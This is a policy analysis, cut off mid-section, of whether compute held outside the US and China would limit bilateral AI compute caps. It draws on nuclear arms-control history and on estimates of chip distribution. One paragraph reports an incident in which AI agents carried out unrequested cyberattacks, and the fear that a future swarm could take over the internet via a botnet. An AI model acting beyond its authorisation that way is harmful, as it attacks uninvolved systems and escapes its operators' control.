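# How AI compute held by other countries could limit US–China reductions

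## What a US–China compute cap would limit, and why outsiders matter

Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, supply nearly all of it. The United States and China lead the world in building AI, and no agreement limits how much compute either country may hold or how they may use it. Some researchers have proposed such a limit, and since September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies have spoken in favour of slower development.

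A compute cap negotiated between the United States and China would bind only those two countries. Other states and companies based in them also own AI chips, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough chips can download, run and modify. In this report, a third holder is any state, company or developer with AI compute outside the agreement. If third holders kept building while the United States and China cut, one of the two might at some point refuse to go lower. The level at which the cuts stop is called the floor. Nuclear negotiators faced a version of this problem with the British, French and Chinese arsenals.

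### How to count compute

Developers need compute both to train AI models and to run them. During training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more compute with every user and task. Owners can switch much of the hardware between training and inference.

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" (the most capable models of their day). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was arguing for export controls on chips, so it had a reason to stress the point. Compute also suits a treaty because inspectors can count chips, while ideas and data are easy to copy and hard to see.

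The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A stock of chips needs a different unit, one that measures how fast the chips work. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre chip) with the same computing power. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training.

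The number of FLOP that a given number of H100-equivalents can perform depends on how long they run. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data, so this example assumes they reach 40% of their theoretical speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and a million would perform the same number in ten days.

The conversion is imprecise because a chip that matches the H100 on operations per second may have less memory or slower links to other chips, and memory and link speed both matter a great deal in training. Two governments with different chips in their countries would probably argue about the conversion rate.

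### A cap on chips and a cap on training runs

A stock cap limits the total AI chips a party may hold or operate. A party with a million H100-equivalents that accepted a stock cap of 100,000 would have to destroy, hand over or verifiably switch off nine-tenths of what it owned. That would slow both its training and its inference, but the remaining chips could still complete the very large training run in the example above, in 100 days instead of ten.

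A training-run cap limits the FLOP used to train any one AI system. The same party could keep all million chips under such a cap and use them to serve customers, run experiments, or do any number of smaller runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, along with dangerous AI research, and leave today's safe applications available. They treat verification as a key part of the design because the parties do not trust each other.

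Outsiders matter more under a stock cap than under a training-run cap. If a party to a training-run cap saw an outsider pulling ahead, it could exceed the limit within days, because it would still have the hardware. With a stock cap, it would first have to reacquire the chips, which could take months or years. So a government worried about outsiders has more reason to resist deep cuts in its stock than a low limit on its training runs. One drawback of a training-run cap is that each party also has to worry that the other will use its idle chips to break the limit just as quickly. Another is that it doesn't limit inference, including the use of existing AI systems to develop better ones.

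### The floor argument

Suppose the United States and China each hold 100 units of compute and the largest third holder has 5, so each party leads it by 20 to 1. If the two sign a stock cap of 50 units each and the third holder stays at 5, their lead falls to 10 to 1. At a cap of 20, it falls to 4 to 1. If a party has decided that 4 to 1 is its margin, meaning the smallest lead it will accept, it will not cut below 20 units.

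In symbols, if T is what the third holder has and m is the margin, the floor F is

F = m × T

With a margin of 4 and a third holder at 5, the floor is 20. If the third holder doubles its stock to 10, the floor doubles to 40, and a party that has already cut to 20 will want to build back up. Governments can foresee this, so they will base their decisions on the stock the third holder could have by the time they had noticed and responded, which is more than it has today.

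The United States and China may want different margins and worry about different outsiders. If the American floor is 20 and the Chinese floor is 30, an equal cap cannot go below 30.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. Third holders may not be free to keep building, since they mostly buy their chips from suppliers that the parties or their allies can influence. A ratio of chips is also only a rough guide to a ratio of abilities, because a developer can learn from models that others have published. The margin is a political judgment with no agreed basis. Finally, the floor limits reductions only if someone proposes going below it, so a floor of 2 units would not matter if nobody proposed going below 30.

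### Three different fears

People who say that outsiders limit what the US and China can agree to may be worried about quite different dangers, and the lowest compute cap the two countries could accept is different for each.

The most obvious fear, and the one the formula describes, is that a third holder of compute overtakes both parties. This threatens the United States and China, so both have an interest in keeping the third holder small. If they succeed, this kind of floor on their compute should fall.

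A third holder that is friendly to one side causes trouble much sooner, while its compute is still far below either party's. With the cap at 20, if an American ally holds 10 units outside the agreement, Beijing may well see 30 units facing its 20. It could then demand an offset, an extra allowance to make up for the ally's compute, and Washington could reply that the ally makes its own decisions. Counting by bloc comes naturally to both sides. Anthropic describes the present lead in compute as belonging to "democracies" and coming from American and allied innovation, and a Chinese negotiator could group the countries the same way.

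A country that was neutral when the parties signed might not stay neutral. Both governments are increasingly focused on Southeast Asia in their efforts to build AI partnerships, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). Chips in one country can also be used by another. In the week of the November summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. A treaty that counted chips only by location would attribute that computing power to the host country rather than to China.

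The remaining fear is that a third holder builds something dangerous, however much compute the two parties have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was writing about the leading companies, but if some quantity of compute is enough to produce such a swarm, a third holder that has that much is dangerous whether the two parties hold 100 units each or 20.

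Extra American or Chinese chips help against that danger only if they can be used for defence. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei counts well-made AI among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, the danger is a reason for a floor, but the level of that floor depends on what defence requires and has no fixed relation to the third holder's stock. If he is wrong, the danger is a reason to bring the third holder under control, but not a reason for a floor, because keeping one's own chips does nothing to achieve that control.

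### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Negotiations on such a cap have not begun. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to talk about. Events in the months since have largely matched their assessment.

The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the fact sheet with the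 Chinese State Council's version, which is nearly identical but still calls the technology AI.

Neither government has explained much about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

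Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its readout, China called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

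The two governments have not announced a ceiling on chips, a limit on the size of a training run, or a timetable for either. For now, American policy works against a cap. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs needed to keep their technological lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips, AsiaOne reported. His concern was China rather than other countries that hold compute. Those countries become the main obstacle only once the United States and China have found a way to trust each other to keep to a cap.

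Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). A deal between two countries fits that position better than a worldwide one, but it would leave other countries that hold compute free to build more.

### What company leaders are asking for

The pressure for a slower pace has come largely from inside the industry. In the September essay, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed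 to do unilaterally. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race.

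Amodei asks for something narrower than a compute cap. By pacing he does not mean halting training, and the November essay describes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The same essay restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing may see that as an invitation for both countries to slow down from unequal positions.

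The three-step outline would require very little of those who hold compute outside the US and China. Its second step would include companies in other democracies. Its third step covered authoritarian governments in general in September but had narrowed to China by November. Yet the November essay also refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports remarks from early December in which Amodei was willing to consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. He preferred measures including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The export controls and distillation limits could restrain even developers who never sign an agreement.

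Thorbecke reports similar appeals from two people in China. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said AI systems that can improve themselves would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". An official of China's National Development and Reform Commission said safety was too large a problem for any one country. Neither statement mentions a limit on compute.

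In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks which capabilities a lead in AI would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. A negotiator who insisted on a margin over a third holder of compute would need to answer the same questions.

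### Four questions, in order

Whether outsiders would stop the United States and China from cutting their compute depends partly on who else holds compute, how much they hold, and whose side they are on. An analyst has to start with these facts, because the remedy for a friendly holder that keeps the two powers from cutting further is different from the remedy for a hostile or careless one.

The next question is how much compute those holders would need to do what the parties fear. If they would need a lot, even a large stock may be harmless. But a small stock may be enough if its owner can start from a published model, or train by distillation with a fraction of the compute used for the original.

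The floor can be estimated only after that, with an explicit margin for each party and an allowance for growth, and then compared with proposed caps. If the floor is well below the caps, the parties can deal with outsiders later. If it is above them, the parties could try to lower it by limiting outsiders' hardware, including outsiders in the agreement, or adding terms that let the parties rebuild if an outsider grows too large.

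## Check the nuclear precedent: did British, French and Chinese arsenals stop bilateral cuts?

For more than fifty years, Soviet and then Russian negotiators have argued on and off that they cannot ignore British and French nuclear weapons when agreeing to limits with the United States. American officials now make a similar argument about China's weapons. Both are versions of the floor argument, and the negotiating record is long enough to test them.

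Most of the nuclear record is evidence against the idea that other countries' arsenals set a floor on bilateral cuts. At the end of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, meaning warheads on weapons able to reach the other's homeland. The last US–Russian treaty lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and none of the bilateral agreements up to then restricted British, French or Chinese weapons. But that treaty expired in February 2026, and this time the American government gave China's growing arsenal as a main reason for letting the limits lapse.

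Britain and France are American allies in NATO, so Moscow saw their weapons as an addition to the American side. Soviet negotiators asked for "compensation", the original form of the offset claim. China, by contrast, was on bad terms with both superpowers by the late 1960s.

### Allied submarines, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Schroeder (1987), in *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces*, recounts that Soviet diplomats seemed more worried about China at first. They wanted the superpowers to agree on how to respond to "provocative attacks" by third countries. They then turned to NATO, proposing to call any weapon strategic if it could hit the territory of either superpower. That definition covered British and French missiles and American aircraft based in Europe, but not the Soviet missiles that could hit Western Europe.

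Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that third-country forces were beyond the scope of the talks. He also warned President Nixon that the issue could divide the United States from its allies.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze their missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. In a statement of its own, reprinted in *Third-Country Nuclear Forces and Possible Measures for Multilateral Arms Control* (Pifer and Tyson, 2016), the Soviet delegation said it would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The United States accounted for 41 of the submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies built more, the delegation said, the Soviet Union would have "the right to a corresponding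 increase" in its own fleet.

The United States answered that it did "not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". The agreement contains nothing about British or French forces.

It did, however, allow the Soviet Union 62 submarines with 950 launchers, against 44 submarines with 710 launchers for the United States. Some analysts have taken that gap as unspoken compensation, though Schroeder notes that others disagree. Pifer and Tyson explain the larger Soviet launcher totals more simply, by pointing out that the United States had many more bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and was starting to put several warheads on each missile. Whatever the American motive, the Soviet Union got the higher limits without the United States accepting the principle of compensation.

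### A claim traded away, 1974

Soviet negotiators raised the matter again in the second round, SALT II. By then some American officials privately thought the Soviets had a point. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) quotes a memorandum in which Henry Kissinger told President Ford that British and French submarine missiles were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them".

Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Brezhnev dropped the claim about allied forces, and Ford stopped asking for cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles, which American planners feared most. Kissinger told reporters that there had been no compensation of any kind. The journalist Strobe Talbott later wrote that Soviet officials regarded their heavy missiles as compensation, but Schroeder points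 out that Talbott gave no source.

Zubenko also links the claim to another bargain. American negotiators wanted to count the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Once the Backfire was off the agenda, Moscow said much less about Britain and France.

The treaty that Brezhnev and President Carter signed in 1979 limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, and again left the allies out. The US Senate never approved it, though the United States broadly kept to its limits until 1986. At the signing summit, Brezhnev insisted that France, Britain and China would have to join the next round. Carter recalled in his memoirs that when he offered to be responsible for France and Britain if the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would be responsible for China, Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

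### The demand to match 162 missiles, 1981–83

Moscow pressed the claim hardest in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this class.

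Soviet negotiators responded by proposing that each side cut to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with 255 British and French systems, 162 of them missiles, counted in the Western total. That would have left the United States with 45. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union, one for every British and French missile.

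In May 1983 Andropov proposed matching British and French warheads instead of missiles. By the Soviet count, the two countries had 434 warheads. Each SS-20 carried three, so the Soviet Union would need 145 missiles to match them, 17 fewer than in its December offer. But Britain was planning to go from 128 strategic warheads to as many as 512 in the 1990s, and France was modernising too, so the number of SS-20s allowed under the proposal would have grown.

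This claim differs from the margin in the floor formula. Andropov asked for equality with Britain and France on top of whatever the United States had, not to stay several times stronger than them. Under that rule, the Soviet total could not go below 162 missiles, the size of the allied force, even if the United States had none.

Western governments rejected the idea for several reasons. The United States would not bargain over weapons it neither owned nor controlled. President Mitterrand of France objected that two foreign countries would be deciding about French submarines while leaving their own out of the discussion. Another objection was that if the Soviet Union could match the United States, Britain and France combined, it would be stronger than any one of them.

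London and Paris left open the possibility of joining arms control later. According to Schroeder, they first wanted drastic cuts in the superpowers' strategic arsenals, limits on missile defences and reductions in the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. This was hard to reconcile with Moscow's demand that the British and French arsenals be counted before it made much deeper cuts.

Even so, Soviet negotiators pressed the demand less firmly in private than in public. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package on a walk in the woods near Geneva. It gave each side 75 launchers in Europe and made no allowance for British or French missiles. Washington and Moscow both rejected it. In November 1983, by Nitze's account, Kvitsinsky suggested that each side cut 572 warheads, which would have ruled out the American deployment, and leave compensation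 for the British and French missiles to later talks. Kvitsinsky maintained that the idea was Nitze's. The American missiles began to arrive, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November.

### Large cuts with third arsenals left out, 1987–2010

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, first offered to negotiate with Britain and France directly. In January 1986 he asked them to freeze their forces instead. At the Reykjavik summit that October he was ready to drop the compensation demand for intermediate-range missiles, and on 28 February 1987 he separated those missiles from the other disputes. Two days later his chief of staff confirmed that British and French forces were out of the INF talks, but said both countries would have to join the disarmament process eventually.

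The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 missiles, while Britain and France had given up nothing. Zubenko quotes Gorbachev telling his defence minister in 1987, "There will be no war with Britain or France." If he meant it, he no longer believed in the threat that the offset was supposed to balance.

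The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991 and allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Soviet negotiators had raised compensation in the early START talks too, but the limits were again equal and covered only US and Soviet forces. In 2002 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to cut each side's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Pifer and Tyson found that Russia made no effort to include British or French forces in those short negotiations.

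New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told Zubenko that Russia did not bring up the British and French arsenals because there was so little time. The treaty's text, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), has two relevant references to third countries. In the preamble, the parties look forward to expanding the process, "including to a multilateral approach". Article XIII forbids either party to transfer its strategic weapons to anyone else but exempts existing patterns of cooperation, which allowed the United States to keep supplying Britain with Trident missiles.

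These cuts are strong evidence that third arsenals did not set a floor at any level down to 1,550, but weaker evidence about what happens when a third arsenal grows, because the French and British arsenals were shrinking. France cut its arsenal from 540–600 warheads at the end of the Cold War to about 290, and Britain also made deep cuts. Zubenko thinks those reductions are one plausible reason for Russia's silence in the early 2000s.

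### The stalemate below 1,550

In June 2013 Obama proposed that the United States and Russia each cut their deployed strategic warheads by up to another third, to between 1,000 and 1,100. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, replied that any further steps would have to be multilateral, because they would bring the two countries "to levels comparable" with other nuclear arsenals. In 2016 his ministry's spokeswoman added that the first other countries to include should be Washington's NATO allies.

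Russia had other reasons to refuse, including American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, and relations grew much worse after it seized Crimea in 2014. So we can't tell from the refusal alone how much the British and French arsenals mattered.

Russia's later actions suggest that these arsenals mattered less to it than Lavrov's reply implied. After 2018 its diplomats repeatedly called for talks with all nuclear-armed states, yet in February 2021 Russia extended New START for five years without amendment. When President Putin suspended Russian participation two years later, he said that before any return, Russia had to know "how we will account for" the French and British arsenals. Even then, Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty expired.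 He asked the United States to do the same and not to upset the existing balance, singling out American missile defence plans, but he did not ask for limits on any other country.

The United States had meanwhile begun to make the third-country argument itself. The first Trump administration tried to draw China into three-way talks. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, answered much as Britain and France had in the 1980s. He said that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. When the Biden administration extended New START in 2021, it said it would also pursue arms control to reduce the dangers from China's growing arsenal.

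New START expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to Putin's offer. The next day Thomas DiNanno, speaking for the United States in Geneva, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". He said that China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and that it refused to contribute to disarmament. He also complained at length about weapons that Russia had kept outside the treaty, including thousands of shorter-range ones. Russia's representative replied that any serious multilateral talks would have to include Britain and France.

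### The five arsenals

Most governments publish little about their stockpiles, so the figures below are largely outside estimates. The 2016 figures come from Pifer and Tyson, and the January 2025 figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Both columns include deployed and reserve warheads but exclude retired ones waiting to be dismantled.

| Country | 2016 | January 2025 |
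|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 4,670 | about 3,700 |
| Russia | 4,490 | about 4,300 |
| China | 260 | about 600 |
| France | 300 | about 290 |
| Britain | 215 | about 225 |

Of the three smaller powers, only China changed its stockpile much in those nine years, more than doubling it. Zubenko cites American estimates that China's arsenal could reach 1,500 warheads by 2035.

Britain and France no longer plan to shrink their arsenals. In 2021 Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads, after earlier promising to cut to 180, and in 2023 it kept the higher figure. France is preparing an air base at Luxeuil for 40 nuclear-capable Rafale jets and, by 2035, a new hypersonic missile. French leaders have also been promoting a larger European role for their nuclear weapons, which Germany's chancellor has endorsed in general terms.

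In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, though each would still decide for itself whether to use its own. Closer coordination gives Moscow a better case for adding the two arsenals together, but it doesn't give Washington any more authority to negotiate about them.

### How the ratios change at lower levels

Some arithmetic supports Lavrov's argument. In 2016 France had about 280 deployed strategic warheads and Britain about 120, a total of 400. That is close to the 434 that Soviet negotiators counted in 1983, although the two arsenals grew and then shrank in between. The table keeps the allied figure at 400 to show the effect of changing only the bilateral limit. It also compares each limit with a Chinese stockpile of 600 and with the 1,000 that American officials expect by 2030.

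| Limit for each party | Ratio to Britain and France together (400) | US, Britain and France against Russia | Ratio to China at 600 | Ratio to China at 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6,000 | 15.0 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 1,550 | 3.9 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.40 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

At 6,000 warheads each for the United States and the Soviet Union, British and French forces gave the Western side an advantage of about 7%, which a Soviet planner could treat as negligible. At 1,000 each, the same forces would give it an advantage of 40%, even if Britain and France built nothing new.

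But the table exaggerates the relative size of third arsenals, because New START limited only deployed strategic warheads. The United States and Russia had thousands more in reserve or on shorter-range weapons. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Chinese columns exaggerate more, because they compare China's entire stockpile with a limit on deployed weapons. In 2016, Pifer and Tyson listed no deployed Chinese strategic warheads.

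Pifer and Tyson compare total stockpiles instead and find the basis for Lavrov's claim unclear. If the United States and Russia had halved their stockpiles in 2016, each would still have had seven times as many warheads as any third country. That argument is weaker now because China's stockpile has grown. Half of Russia's 2025 stockpile would be about 3.6 times the size of China's, and half of the US stockpile would be about 3.1 times.

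Pifer and Tyson measure each third country separately, which makes sense if the fear is that one of them will catch up. But Russia complains that it faces three Western arsenals at once, and assessing that complaint requires adding them together.

Russia's past decisions put a rough limit on the margin it needs. It accepted 1,550 warheads when Britain and France together had about 400 deployed, so it needed at most about 3.9 times their total. It rejected 1,100, or 2.75 times their total. If third arsenals had been the only reason for the refusal, the margin would lie between those two ratios and the floor between 1,100 and 1,550 warheads. But Russia had several other reasons, so only the upper limits are reliable, and the true floor could be well below 1,100.

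The argument that other countries' arsenals limit bilateral cuts is much harder to dismiss when the goal is zero. After Reykjavik, where Reagan had proposed to abolish all ballistic missiles, his secretary of state, George Shultz, said that Washington and Moscow were not going to do so and "leave some other countries with them". Britain, France and China would have to be persuaded to join. The same administration had spent years refusing to count British and French missiles, so it evidently accepted that other countries' arsenals set a floor for cuts, but one far below the levels then under negotiation.

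The INF Treaty eliminated one class of weapon from both parties' arsenals, and third countries' missiles later became a source of trouble. From 2005, Russian officials complained that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and others were free to build missiles that Russia could not have. Most of these countries were much closer to Russia than to the United States. In 2007 Putin proposed making the treaty global, but few countries were interested, partly because some relied on such missiles as their main deterrent.

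In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations as the reason. Still, the episode is the best evidence in the nuclear record that third-country weapons can weaken a party's commitment to a limit it has already accepted.

### Bargaining leverage or a real concern?

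Schroeder and Zubenko both studied why Moscow repeatedly made a demand and then dropped it. Schroeder, a US Navy lieutenant writing just as the INF Treaty was concluded, saw it mainly as a tactic. Soviet negotiators called British and French missiles strategic in talks on strategic weapons and theatre weapons in talks on theatre weapons. They put little direct pressure on London or Paris. She argued that their aim in the early 1980s was to stop the American deployment and divide NATO, and that withdrawing an unreasonable demand would also let them look generous.

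Zubenko, writing for the PIR Center, a research organisation in Moscow, largely agrees that the Soviet Union used the issue as leverage. Her conclusion deserves some weight because it goes against the official Russian position. But she also found evidence that Soviet concern about the British and French arsenals outlasted the bargaining. Yuri Nazarkine, who led the Soviet delegation at START I, told her that Moscow had concluded it could not get Britain and France into the talks, but that its military always took their arsenals into account when working out acceptable ceilings with the United States. A Russian general told parliament the same thing when it debated START I.

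Nazarkine's account is plausible, although he was speaking more than thirty years later and former officials have reasons to present their country's policy as consistent. No Soviet planner could have assumed that several hundred warheads aimed at the Soviet Union would go unused in a war with NATO.

If the limits are high enough, a demand to count British and French warheads can be both a sincere concern and a bargaining chip. Suppose that planners in Moscow set aside one warhead for each of the 400 that Britain and France have deployed. Under a limit of 6,000, that leaves 5,600 to set against the American 6,000, a difference too small to hold up a treaty. Under a limit of 1,000, it leaves only 600 against the American 1,000. A government could sincerely want the allies counted in both cases, yet trade the demand away under the higher limit and insist on it under the lower one.

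Moscow dropped its demands over third-country arsenals in 1974 and 1987, which shows that those arsenals did not prevent agreement at the force levels of the time, but not that a similar demand would be a bluff at 1,000 warheads. A fair test would need an American offer that met Russia's other objections and left British and French forces as the only one unresolved, and Washington has never made such an offer. For now, the best evidence is that Russia extended the 1,550-warhead limit in 2021 and offered in 2025 to keep it, with nothing in return from Britain or France.

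Pifer and Tyson suggested a solution that would not require equal limits for five unequal arsenals. The United States and Russia would negotiate a new treaty with limits well below those of New START. Britain, France and China would each make a political commitment not to increase their forces while the two larger powers carried it out. This plan would have suited 2016 better than today, because China now plainly plans to expand its arsenal and would find such a commitment harder to make.

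### Why China is the harder case

The American argument about China is a bigger obstacle to cuts than Moscow's old claim about British and French forces, because China's arsenal is growing fast and the US government has acted on its argument. Soviet leaders dropped their demand when they wanted an agreement, whereas the Trump administration let New START's limits lapse. It could not legally have extended the treaty again, but it could have accepted Putin's informal offer to keep observing the limits.

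That choice would be better evidence of a floor if the administration had given up something it wanted. DiNanno presented the expiry as an opportunity, "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", and mentioned expanding American forces as an option. He also had a separate reason to want a different treaty, because Russia's shorter-range weapons were not subject to limits. China may have been decisive, or it may have been one of several reasons to leave an agreement the administration disliked anyway.

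The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, but it worries about having to deter Russia and China together. If it insisted on matching both, 1,550 Russian and 1,000 Chinese warheads would justify 2,550 American ones, 1,000 more than New START allowed. As the floor argument implies, a growing third holder can push a party back above a level it has already cut to.

DiNanno went further and said that China had used the period of American and Russian restraint to begin expanding its arsenal. That arsenal more than doubled while New START was in force, which is consistent with this claim but does not show that the treaty caused the growth. China had other reasons to build, including its rivalry with the United States in Asia.

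If the United States counts China's weapons together with Russia's, Russia can ask why it may not do the same with American, British and French weapons. Zubenko argues that Moscow would see a three-way treaty with China as accepting that a country may count its adversaries' weapons together. Moscow would have the stronger case on this point, because Britain and France are bound to the United States by treaty, while Russia and China have no mutual defence commitment. A British diplomat told Zubenko that none of the three Western countries would agree to share a ceiling.

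## Count the compute held outside the two parties

Compute is harder to assign to a country than submarines were in the nuclear talks, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer from a third. Estimates of how much compute is held outside the US and China can differ severalfold depending on whether the analyst counts by location, owner or customer.

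### Where the chips have gone since 2022

The simplest method is to count compute by the country it is in. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, did this in October 2026 using customs records and data on China's own chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. That is more than China's share, but it is spread across many countries.

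Customs records are useful here because most of the world's advanced AI chips cross at least one border on their way to a data centre. As *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains, factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them.

Converting these shares into quantities requires a world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of all AI compute, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower total of just over 15 million, from January 2026. If the total was 20 million, the United States had about 14.4 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3.6 million. These numbers are rough because the shares include part of 2026 and the total does not. The Chinese figure is consistent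 with another Epoch estimate that some 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would make up about a third of China's compute.

The American share of new compute is rising. 何 reports that the United States took 78% in the first half of 2026, which left 22% for China and everyone else. If China again took about 10%, third countries' share fell to about 12%. Their stock still grew quickly because the world is installing far more chips than before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that new capacity doubles every nine months, and 12% of a doubled supply is more than 18% of the original one.

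The 18% is what remains after subtracting the American and Chinese shares, so any error in those shares changes it. The Chinese share is the less reliable of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large systems rather than all chips, found 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. If China's share of all compute were also 15% and the American figure above stayed the same, third countries would have 13% instead of 18%.

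Chips that move to another country after their first import can cause this error. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's figures would overestimate the compute held in Malaysia and underestimate China's.

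Each country's share also depends on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower models. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their top speed on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, and a different conversion rate could change the shares.

### One data centre under three rules

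If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer, a treaty could assign those chips to the United States, Malaysia or China.

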